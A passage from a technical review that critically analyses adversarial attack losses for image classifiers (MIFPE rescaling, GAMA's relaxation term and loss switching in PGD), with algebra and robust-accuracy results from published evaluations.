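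The optimiser contributes little to these gains. Without momentum or the shrinking step size, PGD left 55.46% with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE on what appears to be the TRADES model. Adding both refinements lowered each figure by no more than 0.25 points. (The paper's caption names neural level sets, but the final figures match those for TRADES in the main comparison.)

### Changing T and the precision

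To test the rounding explanation, Yu and Xu ran attacks on the TRADES model with T fixed at values from about 0.1 upwards. The attack was strongest near T = 1, weakened as T moved away in either direction, and failed completely once T passed the underflow threshold. In a separate calculation for a single step with two classes in half precision, the relative error followed a similar curve, with its minimum also near T = 1. Yu and Xu conclude from this correlation that relative error is a critical cause of overestimated robustness.

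The attacks were then repeated in half, single and double precision. If rounding error weakened the attack, more precise arithmetic should have strengthened it. Going from half to double precision reduces rounding error by a factor of about four trillion, yet robust accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. The curves for different values of T also had a similar shape at all three precisions, except that underflow set in later at higher precision.

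Yu and Xu conclude that extra precision is not a practical remedy, since it takes a lot of computation and only postpones underflow. But the result also counts against their explanation. Extra precision reduced the numerical error to almost nothing and the problem remained, so the error is probably not the cause, at least on this model.

A rough estimate, which Yu and Xu do not make, supports the same conclusion. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a gap of 10, the true class's weight, 1 − pₜ, is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the two-class case, so rounding changes it by roughly 0.1 per cent. At a gap of 0.8, the change is a few parts in ten million. Errors this small can reverse a pixel's sign step only if the pixel's gradient was already almost zero.

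Rounding should matter more when gaps are between about 17 and 103. In that range, single precision rounds pₜ to exactly 1, which makes the true class's weight zero, while the wrong classes keep nonzero weights. The attack then raises the wrong-class logits without lowering the true one. But the TRADES and hypersphere models have no gaps that large.

### What else scaling changes

Rescaling also changes the relative weights cross-entropy gives the wrong classes, as the earlier example of doubled logits showed. The ratio of two wrong classes' weights is e raised to the difference between their logits, and MIFPE first multiplies that difference by T/Δ. The table gives the leading wrong class's weight divided by the trailing one's for three sets of logits, with T = 1 and the true class's logit listed first.

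| Logits | Gap Δ | Ratio under CE | Ratio under MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 3 | 2.72 | 1.40 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| (2.1, 2, 1) | 0.1 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |

With more than two classes, MIFPE is thus a different loss from cross-entropy, and its sign steps would differ even with exact arithmetic. MIFPE spreads the push more evenly over the wrong classes when the gap is above 1 and concentrates it on the leading wrong class when the gap is below 1. As the leading wrong class catches up with the true class, MIFPE's gradient takes on the direction of the margin loss's gradient. The gradient of the probability margin loss, which also beat both of those losses, does the same.

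The change in weights could explain the result on the hypersphere model. The model's logit gaps are so small that cross-entropy probably gives many wrong classes almost equal weight. MIFPE multiplies the logits, which puts more weight on the highest-scoring wrong class. The margin loss, which targets only that class, already achieves 6.08 points of MIFPE's 7.58-point gain over cross-entropy. Neither underflow nor an error of a few parts in ten million could plausibly account for a difference of that size.

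Yu and Xu tracked images on which cross-entropy failed against the TRADES model and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it. Under MIFPE, the lead fell smoothly past zero. Yu and Xu attribute the stall to rounding error, which they say grows again as the lead approaches zero. However, the attack would stall in the same way in exact arithmetic if it reached a maximum of cross-entropy where the true class still led. At logits (2.1, 2, 1), 27% of cross-entropy's upward push still goes to the third class, compared with almost none of MIFPE's.

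Yu and Xu ran one experiment, again on the TRADES model, to test how the wrong classes affect the attack. They multiplied the logits until the probabilities of a chosen number of the lowest-ranked classes underflowed to zero, and found that the attack was stronger when more logits contributed. They infer that the margin loss and DLR are weaker because they discard logits.

However, this method also changes the weights of the remaining classes. If the lowest logit is 15 below the highest, the attack must multiply all the logits by about 7 to bring the lowest to the point of underflow. A class whose logit was 1 below that of the leading wrong class then has a thousandth of that class's weight, compared with 37% under ordinary cross-entropy. Removing more classes requires an even larger multiplier. So the experiment mainly compares degrees of weight concentration, and it shows that extreme concentration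 weakens the attack on this model.

Other experiments with rescaling fit the change-of-loss explanation better than the numerical one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a model trained with GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 53.76% under a 20-step PGD attack. On a retrained copy, the same attack with the logits multiplied by 10 reduced accuracy to 43.89%. Multiplying the logits widens every gap between them, which makes underflow more likely, so the attack cannot have improved by avoiding underflow.

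Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits gives stronger gradients, but the size of the gradient doesn't affect the sign steps they used. They cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment in support, although Croce and Hein divided the logits. The multiplication more plausibly helped by shifting weight towards the leading wrong class. A scale that suits one model can be badly wrong for another. The same multiplication weakened the attack on two other adversarially trained models, raising robust accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61% on one and from 46.79% to 68.63% on the other.

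*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise reports that PGD's results changed clearly when the logits were rescaled by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that standard PGD overestimated the robustness of four models by more than 7%. It links such failures to very large logits and to softmax outputs so similar that the loss barely changes from step to step. Outputs this similar mean the model has low confidence, whereas underflow is caused by high confidence.

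Yu and Xu come close to acknowledging that MIFPE changes the loss. They write that floating-point errors are "not the sole cause" of failed attacks, and they list it as an advantage of MIFPE that T can adjust how many logits take part. But they also say that MIFPE "still represents the original CE loss faithfully", and they credit its gains to reduced numerical error. They did not test the effect of changing the class weights while keeping the numerical error the same.

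### The 2025 theory

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, set out to derive the best value. They treat untargeted and targeted attacks separately, and within each they separate the steps before the attack succeeds from those after it. Their new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes T at every step:

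| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | the T that maximises (T/Δ)(1 − p₁) | max{1, λΔ / (z₁ − zₜ)} |
| Targeted at class k | max{1, λΔ / (z₁ − zₖ)} | the T that maximises (T/Δ)(1 − p₁) |

Here p₁ is the top-ranked class's probability after scaling, and λ is the gap at which underflow begins (103 in single precision).

For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the derivation splits the cross-entropy gradient into terms for the differences between logits adjacent in rank. The most important term is the gradient of the runner-up's logit minus the true class's, which has the coefficient (T/Δ)(1 − p₁). Yu and colleagues assume that rounding can change this term by up to a fixed amount: 2⁻¹⁰ in half precision, 2⁻²³ in single and 2⁻⁵² in double. The relative error is then at most that amount divided by the size of the term, so the best T is the one that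 makes the coefficient largest, whatever the precision.

With two classes, the maximum is at T ≈ 1.28 regardless of the gap between the logits. For logits (5, 2, 1), it is at T ≈ 1.29, which makes the ratio of the two wrong classes' weights 1.54 instead of 1.40. Using the theoretical T therefore changes the original loss only slightly in such cases.

The derivation is weak because it assumes a fixed rounding error. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, so a smaller number normally has a proportionally smaller rounding error. Doubling a stored number changes its exponent and leaves its relative error the same, but the paper's formula would halve the bound on that relative error. Unless underflow matters, making a coefficient larger does not in itself make it more accurate. The chosen T may still be good, but the derivation does not show that it minimises rounding error.

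The other formula, which contains λ, can raise T to the underflow limit when the second-ranked class is the true class in an untargeted attack or the target in a targeted one. The softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the top-ranked class, and the gradient becomes that of a difference between two logits. In both cases, a method for computing cross-entropy accurately has turned it into a margin loss. This cannot affect robust accuracy in untargeted attacks, because the classifier has already misclassified the input. It could matter for targeted attacks, but Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted ones.

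Yu and colleagues compared T-MIFPE with MIFPE on 30 models, using 100 steps and one random seed. The largest improvement was 0.19 points, and most were below 0.05. Six models showed no change, and T-MIFPE was worse on both ImageNet models, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. The researchers call the gains modest and say both losses are already close to the limit of what an attack can achieve.

Many of the models left little room to improve on MIFPE, but a CIFAR-10 model trained to keep images far from the decision boundary left more. On that model, MIFPE reduced robust accuracy to 47.24%, while AutoAttack, with many more steps, reduced it to 39.76%, more than seven points lower. T-MIFPE, which uses the refined T, reduced it to 47.05%, an improvement of 0.19 points over MIFPE.

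## How does the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack use its added term?

Like MIFPE, which rescales the logits, the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) changes how strongly the loss gradient pushes towards each wrong class. It does this by adding a term to the loss for the first quarter of the run. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* to stop attacks from heading early towards a wrong class that they then fail to reach. In the paper's diagram, an image lies near two wrong classes, C2 and C3. The initial gradient leads PGD towards C2, and the run ends with the image still classified correctly, although PGD could have got it misclassified as C3. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack would find that error by giving each wrong class its own run, but it needs more runs as the number of classes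 grows. GAMA was meant to achieve a similar effect in a single run.

### The loss and its schedule

Let pⱼ be the probability of class j at the current altered picture and cⱼ its probability at the clean picture. GAMA maximises

L = pₘ − pₜ + λ Σⱼ (pⱼ − cⱼ)²

where t is the true class and m the highest-scoring wrong class. The first part is the probability margin loss, which GAMA used four years before Xie and colleagues proposed it as a loss in its own right. The sum is the relaxation term. It grows as the classifier's output moves away from its output on the clean picture, in whatever direction, and λ sets its weight.

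The standard CIFAR-10 attack takes 100 steps:

1. Shift every pixel value of the clean picture by +ε or −ε at random, so that the run starts at a corner of the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of L with λ = 50, move every pixel value by 2ε according to the gradient's sign, and project back into the ball.
3. Repeat, lowering λ by 2 after each step. It reaches zero after 25 steps, and from then on the attack maximises the probability margin alone.
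4. Cut the step size tenfold at step 60 and again at step 85, from 2ε to 0.2ε and then 0.02ε.

For the first 60 steps, the attack uses a step size of 2ε, which sends almost every pixel value to one end of its interval. The attack therefore jumps from corner to corner, and the gradient signs at one corner determine the next. Sriramanan and colleagues saw the loss oscillate during this phase but considered the wide steps important for exploring the ball. The relaxation term acts only during this phase, because λ reaches zero about 35 steps before the step size first drops.

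The weight λ has to fall because the relaxation term increases with any large change in the output, including a change towards the right answer. Suppose the clean output is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the true class first. At λ = 50, the loss is 18 at (1, 0, 0), where all the probability is on the true class, but only 2.35 at (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), which is a misclassification. At λ = 0, the two losses are −1 and 0.1, so the misclassification has the higher loss, as the attack requires.

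The starting value of λ does not seem to need fine tuning, at least on CIFAR-10, where the attack's strength against a TRADES model was stable over a wide range of values up to 100. MNIST needed different settings, which Sriramanan and colleagues attribute to its more complex loss surface. For MNIST, they started λ at 5, lowered it over 50 steps, and used an initial step size of ε.

GAMA also has a variant that replaces PGD with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each step moves every pixel value a fraction γ of the way towards the end of its interval that the gradient's sign favours:

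δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(∇L)

Here δ is the current change to the image. With ε at eight brightness levels and γ = 0.5, a pixel with δ = +4 moves to +6 if its gradient is positive and to −2 if it is negative. The result always stays within the ε-ball, so the attack needs no projection. Each position is also a weighted average of past gradient signs, with the latest counting most, so the Frank-Wolfe variant depends on earlier gradients in a way that PGD with steps of 2ε does not. In the 100-step attack, γ starts at 0.5 and is divided by five at steps 60 and 85. The two variants came within 0.11 points of each other on all ten CIFAR-10 models in the main comparison. With only 10 steps, Frank-Wolfe was stronger by about 0.7 points on the one model tested, so Sriramanan and colleagues recommend it for training, which allows few attack steps.

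### What the term does to the gradient

The chain rule gives the gradient of the relaxation term:

Σⱼ 2λ(pⱼ − cⱼ) ∇pⱼ

Sriramanan and colleagues describe this sum in words. Its consequences, which they do not work out, follow by algebra.

The relaxation term weights each class's probability gradient in proportion to how far that probability has moved from its value on the clean image. At the clean image every weight is zero, so the term has no effect there, however large λ is. The probability margin always gives a weight of +1 to the leading wrong class and −1 to the true class. The relaxation term's weight on a class reaches a magnitude of 1 once that class's probability has moved by 1/(2λ), which is 0.01 at λ = 50, about 0.02 at step 13 (λ = 26) and 0.25 at step 25 (λ = 2). For most of its 25 steps, the term therefore outweighs the margin unless the probabilities have hardly moved.

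The next table shows the effect on a classifier with four classes, where A is the true class. Class C has gained more probability than class B but is still slightly less probable. The last two columns give the weights on the logit gradients.

| Class | Clean probability | Current probability | Probability margin alone | GAMA at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.36 | −5.52 |
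| B | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.27 | +2.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.07 | +2.84 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.02 | +0.48 |

The probability margin pushes C about a quarter as hard as it pushes B. Adding the relaxation term makes the push on C the stronger one, because C has gained 0.09 and B has gained 0.04. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect a sign step, but this change in their ratio can reverse the direction in which the step changes some pixels.

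Sriramanan and colleagues compare this preference to momentum. A class that has already gained attracts more of the next step, which they say takes account of the cumulative effect of earlier steps and makes the attack less sensitive to random local gradients. The comparison is loose, because Auto-PGD's momentum depends on the path the attack has taken, whereas the relaxation term depends only on the current output and the reference output. Still, a class that has gained quickly may well be one the attack can reach, and MultiTargeted uses separate runs to find such classes. The preference could also mislead the attack, since a class that gains quickly at first may level off before it overtakes the true class.

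### When the term changes nothing

Suppose the true class has lost probability d, the leading wrong class has gained d, and the other classes' probabilities have not changed. The true and leading wrong classes' probability gradients then have total weights −(1 + 2λd) and +(1 + 2λd). The loss gradient is therefore a positive multiple of the probability margin's gradient, so the sign step is the same with or without the relaxation term. The term can change the step's direction only if the probabilities of other wrong classes have changed or the true class has gained probability.

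With two classes there are no other wrong classes. The whole loss reduces to a function of the true class's probability:

L = 1 − 2pₜ + 2λ(pₜ − cₜ)²

and its slope with respect to pₜ is −2 + 4λ(pₜ − cₜ). Whenever pₜ is below its clean value, both parts of the slope are negative. The attack then lowers pₜ exactly as the probability margin alone would, pixel for pixel. In that regime, any gain from the relaxation term must come from how it chooses among several wrong classes. A test on two-class problems, such as the filled and blank ballot bubbles that Mahmood and colleagues attacked, should therefore show little or no gain from the term. Sriramanan and colleagues did not report one.

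If pₜ has risen above its clean value by more than 1/(2λ), the slope turns positive and the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. For example, if the clean probability is 0.80 and the random start raises it to 0.83, the slope at λ = 50 is +4, and the attack keeps raising pₜ until λ has fallen far enough. It still has about 75 steps with the plain margin in which to recover.

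The relaxation term also can't restore a gradient lost to underflow, whatever it contributes on ordinary robust models. If softmax saturates so completely that every ∇pⱼ rounds to zero, the term's gradient is zero too, because it is a weighted sum of the ∇pⱼ.

### Clean picture or noisy start?

The paper's equation and text both measure how far the output moves from its value on the clean image. The printed algorithm appears to use a different reference: its fourth line, in both Sriramanan and colleagues' conference version and the preprint, defines x₀ as the clean image plus the random noise, which is also the attack's starting point. The README of the released code does not specify which reference the attack uses, so anyone who wants to reproduce GAMA exactly would need to check the attack function.

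If the reference is the noisy start, the relaxation term is zero at the first step, so that step depends only on the probability margin. The term therefore cannot supply the "initial direction" that the paper attributes to it. It can influence later steps, but only by reinforcing the direction already set by the margin or by responding to side effects of that first step.

If the reference is the clean picture, the term is active from the first step and favours whichever classes the random noise raised. If the noise raised the true class, the term may push the attack in the wrong direction. Sriramanan and colleagues prefer starting at a corner to starting with uniform noise because a corner is farther from the clean picture and so, they argue, gives more reliable gradients at first. This argument is more consistent with the clean picture being the reference, since a larger initial distance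 from it would help the relaxation term take effect.

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) released with the paper, one reviewer noted that the term is zero when the attack starts from the clean input. The reviewer thought the term would act much like the margin from the second step on, and asked how it helped. The reviewer also reported that the submitted code seemed to minimise the term, and two others pointed out that the submitted equation had the margin's sign reversed. The published equation corrects the sign, and the published attack maximises both parts. Only the accompanying training method minimises the distance, so that the network learns to keep its outputs stable.

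### Graduated optimisation

The paper's main theoretical justification is graduated optimisation. To find the highest peak of a bumpy function, this technique first climbs a smoothed version with fewer peaks, then reduces the smoothing in stages, continuing each time from the point it has reached. Sriramanan and colleagues regard the loss at λ = 50 as the smoothed problem and the loss at λ = 0 as the original one.

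They illustrate the idea with a function of a single variable:

f(x) = 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)²

The example function has a low peak of height 1 at x = −1, a valley near x = −0.37 and a high peak of about 5.85 near x = 1.37. A climb that starts at x = −2 with small steps stops at the low peak. Sriramanan and colleagues add λ(x + 2)² to the function and lower λ from 1 to 0. At λ = 1 there is no low peak, and the sum rises from x = −2 to a single peak near x = 1.70. As λ falls, that peak moves to x = 1.37 and the climb follows it. The low peak reappears when λ drops below about 0.33, so the climb must be past it by then.

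The example depends on where the added term is centred. The term λ(x + 2)² pushes away from x = −2, and the high peak happens to lie beyond the low one in that direction. Suppose instead that the climb starts at x = −0.5, just to the left of the valley, and that the added term is centred there, as GAMA does with its reference picture. The slope of f then leads left, away from the high peak. The added term is zero at first and then pushes the climber further in that direction. At λ = 1 the climber stops near −1.16, and it returns to the low peak at −1 as λ falls.

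Graduated optimisation usually smooths a function by averaging it over nearby inputs. Averaging the example function over every point within a distance of 1 from x leaves a single peak at x = 1, which gradient ascent reaches from either side. As the averaging distance shrinks to zero, the peak moves to x = 1.37. For this function, averaging subtracts a multiple of x² and a constant, which flattens the valley between the peaks. GAMA's illustration instead adds a multiple of (x + 2)², which tilts the function until the low peak disappears.

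The theory that Sriramanan and colleagues cite is about averaging. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, proved that the technique works for a family of functions they call σ-nice. They state the definition for minimisation, where the goal is the lowest valley. Let δ be the radius of the ball over which the method averages. A function is σ-nice if two conditions hold at every δ:

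- When δ halves, a lowest point of the new average lies within δ/2 of the old one.
- Within a distance of 3δ from its lowest point, the averaged function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate σ.

Together the conditions ensure that the solution at one scale is a good starting point for the next. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) relaxes the second condition to allow some non-convexity, provided that the smoothed function still has only one stationary point in the region. The theory applies to GAMA only by analogy. Sriramanan and colleagues do not show that an attack loss on a trained network meets either version of the conditions, and even if it did, the result would cover averages of that loss, whereas GAMA adds a squared distance to it.

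More recent work on smoothing doesn't close this gap. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) discusses methods that update the input and the amount of smoothing together, as GAMA does with the picture and λ. It describes their guarantees as purely local, so the methods are guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the smoothed function but not the highest point of the original. It credits a 2025 method with the first global guarantee for Gaussian smoothing, but that method's bound on the number of iterations grows with the fourth power of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input values, that fourth power is about 90 trillion.

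*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (Gal, Wu Fung and Haber, 2026) replaces the uniform average with one that gives exponentially more weight to promising points. This resembles GAMA's heavier weighting of classes that have gained probability, but it estimates each step from gradients at many randomly perturbed points, whereas GAMA computes one gradient at one point.

### A smoother loss surface

Sriramanan and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image with and without the relaxation term. They varied the image along the sign of the loss gradient and along a direction at right angles to it. The loss surface looked smoother with the term included (λ = 25), and they concluded that the term suppresses gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack.

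Adding the relaxation term should make the loss plot smoother for almost any network. The term is a sum of squares that equals zero at the reference image, so near that image it is approximately a bowl with its lowest point there. Adding this bowl with a weight of 25 hides small bumps in the loss surface. It also pushes the attack away from the reference image, but not necessarily towards a misclassification.

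The choice of network weakens this evidence further. The plotted network was trained on adversarial pictures from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single sign step. Such training often produces severe gradient masking. In the paper's evaluation, a network trained this way classified 92.89% of clean pictures correctly and 96.94% under the single-step attack, but 20 steps of ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%, which GAMA cannot lower further. GAMA's gains in the paper's main comparison come from networks that still classify about 44 to 60% of all pictures correctly under GAMA, and the paper has no comparable plot for those networks.

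One NeurIPS reviewer asked for experiments showing what the added term does, rather than landscapes of single examples. Another asked under what conditions the modified gradient would point in a better direction, and why the squared distance should be preferable to cross-entropy, which also involves every class.

### The results in 2020

Whatever the reason, the attack was strong. Sriramanan and colleagues ran it against ten CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps and one random start. The rivals were PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy or DLR, and FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Half of the models appear in this table, with robust accuracy in per cent:

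| Defence | PGD | Auto-PGD, CE | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with extra unlabelled data | 61.86 | 61.81 | 60.85 | 60.88 | 59.81 |
| Training that treats misclassified pictures separately | 62.63 | 61.76 | 58.98 | 57.53 | 57.19 |
| TRADES | 55.60 | 55.30 | 54.18 | 53.92 | 53.29 |
| PGD training (ResNet-50) | 53.49 | 51.78 | 53.03 | 50.67 | 50.04 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.42 | 45.96 | 46.95 | 44.51 | 43.85 |

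(The ResNet-50 uses Mądry and colleagues' training method but is not the network that AutoAttack reduced to 44.04%. Two reviewers had questioned the higher figure.)

GAMA gave the lowest robust accuracy of the five attacks on all ten models. Its lead was 2.05 to 5.44 percentage points over PGD, 0.88 to 3.10 over Auto-PGD with DLR, and 0.31 to 1.07 over FAB. Even the smallest of these leads is 31 images, and a lead on all ten models is unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the other attacks used the probability margin, and they also differed from GAMA in their starting points and step sizes. The table therefore compares whole attacks, and the relaxation term could account for most of GAMA's lead or very little of it.

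GAMA was also faster than FAB, which took about six times as long per run. On every model, a single run of GAMA left robust accuracy 0.10 to 0.81 points lower than five runs of FAB did. In a separate set of evaluations, GAMA came close to the full AutoAttack. On the twelve models whose robust accuracy AutoAttack did not reduce to zero, one run of GAMA left it between 0.01 points lower and 0.73 points higher than AutoAttack did.

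Sriramanan and colleagues say that GAMA is less sensitive to its random start than other attacks. The results on the ten models support this only slightly. Going from one run to five lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.20 points for GAMA, 0.23 for FAB and 0.28 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

The comparison with MultiTargeted is the most relevant to GAMA's purpose. Sriramanan and colleagues ran MultiTargeted five times per picture, once for each of the five highest-scoring wrong classes. A single run of GAMA came within 0.39 points of those five runs on every model and beat them on two. With five runs each, the two attacks were never more than 0.21 points apart, and neither was consistently ahead. So on ten classes, one run of GAMA gives most of the benefit of separate targets, as its designers hoped.

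GAMA was still slightly stronger when it targeted the same five classes in turn. This version gave the lowest robust accuracy on all ten models, 0.08 to 0.40 percentage points below five runs of the ordinary version. On the TRADES model, a longer combination of targeted and untargeted runs, with 20 restarts, lowered robust accuracy to 53.01% and took first place on that defence's public leaderboard.

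Sriramanan and colleagues report that, on 1,000 ImageNet images, the targeted version of GAMA beat every other attack by a wide margin, including ordinary GAMA. This result is in tension with their argument that the relaxation term helps an attack scale to many classes without a run for each. With a thousand classes, an attack has far more wrong classes to choose among, and the term apparently did not guide that choice well enough to make explicit targets unnecessary.

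## What happens when an attack switches losses partway?

An attack that switches losses maximises one loss for some steps and then a different one, continuing from the image it has already reached. This is a single abrupt change, whereas GAMA's loss changes slightly at each step for the first quarter of a run. Antoniou and colleagues tested a very simple version of switching in 2022. They reasoned that because no single loss is strongest on every model, a run with several losses should depend less on which loss the evaluator chooses.

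### The design

Antoniou and colleagues divided 100 PGD steps into two or three equal stages and gave each stage its own loss, chosen from cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. In their main experiments, each run began at the clean image, used sign steps of a fixed size ε/4 and had no restarts. They attacked 25 robust models from RobustBench, 15 trained on CIFAR-10, six on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet.

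The runs are deterministic, so the first 50 steps of a run that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss are identical to those of a run that uses cross-entropy throughout. The code returns the best intermediate image instead of the last one, so an error found in the first stage should still count even if the second stage undoes it.

This simple attack is also fairly weak because it takes short fixed steps. When it starts from the clean image, the margin loss always pushes the image first towards the wrong class that ranks highest there. Some of the gain from switching losses could come from fixing these weaknesses.

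### What switching gained

Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than either loss alone on all 25 models, with the same 100 steps. Compared with the stronger of the two single losses, the average gain was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. Cross-entropy followed by DLR also beat both of its components on every model. Here are three of the models, with robust accuracy in per cent:

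| Model | CE | Margin | DLR | CE, then margin | CE, then DLR | CE, margin, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 with PGD training | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 | 50.29 | 50.22 | 50.27 |
| CIFAR-10, GAIRAT | 66.67 | 60.40 | 60.59 | 59.78 | 59.69 | 59.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.64 | 32.64 | 33.16 | 30.00 | 29.94 | 29.96 |

The margin loss and DLR work about equally well as the second loss. The average gains are larger for DLR (1.4, 1.2 and 2.3 points on the three datasets), mostly because DLR alone is a weaker baseline. On the CIFAR-10 models, the results of the two switched attacks never differed by more than 0.09 points. A third stage added almost nothing and sometimes made the attack slightly weaker. Antoniou and colleagues suspect that 33 steps per stage are too few for each loss to plateau.

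Switching helped most on models where cross-entropy and the margin loss were about equally strong. On the six CIFAR-10 models where the two losses were within a point of each other, switching gained between 1.06 and 2.06 points over the stronger loss. On the other nine, it gained between 0.43 and 1.16. This pattern suggests that the two losses fail on different images. When one loss is much weaker, it succeeds on fewer of the images that the other misses.

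A better optimiser did not make up for using a single loss. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 models averaged only 0.23 points lower under Auto-PGD than under the plain fixed-step attack. Antoniou and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and separately FAB, AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful change, for 100 steps each. The three-stage attack beat all three on every CIFAR-10 model, and beat the best of them by an average of 0.42 points. When it used each rival's step-size schedule instead of fixed steps, it also narrowly beat GAMA and margin decomposition (an attack that maximises one half of the margin loss before the whole) on most of these models. Antoniou and colleagues did not combine switching with Auto-PGD, but a 2026 version does.

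### Which part of the switch matters

Antoniou and colleagues ran several variants that each remove or change one feature of the switched attack. These are the average robust accuracies over the 15 CIFAR-10 models, calculated from their results for each model:

| Attack, 100 steps in total | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CE throughout | 58.47 |
| Margin throughout | 56.95 |
| Margin, then DLR | 56.94 |
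| Weighted sum of CE and margin (better of two weightings for each model) | 56.69 |
| Margin, then CE | 56.20 |
| 50 steps of CE and 50 of margin, both from the clean picture, successes pooled | 56.08 |
| CE, then margin | 55.80 |

Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points on any of the 25 models, compared with using the margin loss alone. Switching from DLR to the margin loss was slightly weaker than the margin loss alone on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. So the gain does not come simply from changing the loss, as it might if any change helped the attack escape a poor position. Antoniou and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the similarity of the two formulas. The gradients fit this explanation, since the direction of DLR's gradient approaches that of the margin loss as the leading wrong class's score approaches the true class's.

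The weighted sum tests whether the two losses would work as well if the attack used them together from the start. Antoniou and colleagues tried weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Even with the better weight for each model, the sum beat the stronger single loss by an average of only 0.16 points, and it did worse on four models.

The algebra of the losses gives this control a simple interpretation. Because the margin loss is the sum of cross-entropy and targeted cross-entropy, a weight of γ on cross-entropy gives

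γ · CE + (1 − γ) · margin = CE + (1 − γ) · targeted CE

A weighted sum includes a fixed amount of targeted cross-entropy throughout the run, while a switched run has none for the first 50 steps and then the full amount. In the control, neither of the two fixed amounts worked as well as adding the targeted part late. A blend whose weights change during the run, such as the probability margin loss, might still work as well.

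Much of the gain from switching can be had by simply trying both losses, because they succeed on different pictures. Pooling the successes of two separate half-length runs, one with each loss, beat the stronger full-length single loss by an average of 0.77 points, about three quarters of the 1.05 points that switching gained. On the ResNet-50 in the first table, pooling broke 149 more pictures than 100 steps of cross-entropy and 184 more than 100 steps of the margin loss.

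The remaining quarter depends on where the second stage begins. The cross-entropy half is the same in both attacks, so the only difference is that the pooled attack starts the margin loss from the clean picture, while the switched attack starts it from the end of the cross-entropy stage. The switched attack did better on all 15 models, by between 0.11 and 0.46 points. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the first stage giving the second a better initialisation, which the pooled attack does not use.

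That explanation holds only when cross-entropy goes first. When the margin loss goes first, the attack is weaker than the pooled runs on all 15 models, by 0.12 points on average, though on several models the difference is only one to three images. The switched attack and the pooled runs share the margin half in this case, so cross-entropy must do slightly worse starting from the end of a margin run than from the clean image. Putting cross-entropy first also beats putting it last on every model, by 0.40 points on average.

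### The jump at the switch

Antoniou and colleagues argue that switching produces the gain by widening the search. As evidence, they plot how far the image moves at each step (the straight-line distance between successive images, averaged over 100 examples) for three CIFAR-10 models. With a single loss, the distance falls as the run proceeds and the search becomes local. With several losses, it falls in the same way during the first stage, rises suddenly at the switch and then falls again.

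If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by a full step of ε/4, or 2/255, the distance is 0.43, close to the top of the plotted range. A pixel value that starts at its clean level reaches the edge of its interval after four steps of the same sign, then stays there as long as the gradient keeps pushing it outwards. Apart from pixels near pure black or white, each value therefore either moves by a full step or does not move, so a distance of 0.2 means that roughly a fifth of the values are still moving.

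A jump at the switch means that the new loss has a different gradient sign at many pixels that were at a limit of their allowed range. Any two sufficiently different losses would produce such a jump. The jump doesn't show that the attack goes on to search new regions, because the pixels could settle into a nearby arrangement or alternate between two.

The plot follows *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), in which Yamamura, Sato and colleagues warned that a search can take long steps without being diverse, for example by jumping between two clusters of points. They measured diversity with an index based on how strongly the last ten points cluster. Antoniou and colleagues adopted the distance plot without the index, and did not plot the run that switches from margin to cross-entropy. If that run's distances also jump, which seems likely, the jump cannot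 explain why only the opposite order improves on pooling.

### A three-class example

Antoniou and colleagues also constructed a small linear example to show how a single loss can fail. The input has two coordinates, and the logits are

z₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂
z₂ = x₁ − 0.01x₂
z₃ = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

At the clean input (−0.45, −0.8), the logits are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488. Class 1 is the true class, and class 2 is narrowly ahead of class 3. The attacker may move the input a straight-line distance of up to ε, which the paper gives as 0.4. Each step has length 2ε, after which the attack projects the input back into the circle of radius ε around the clean input.

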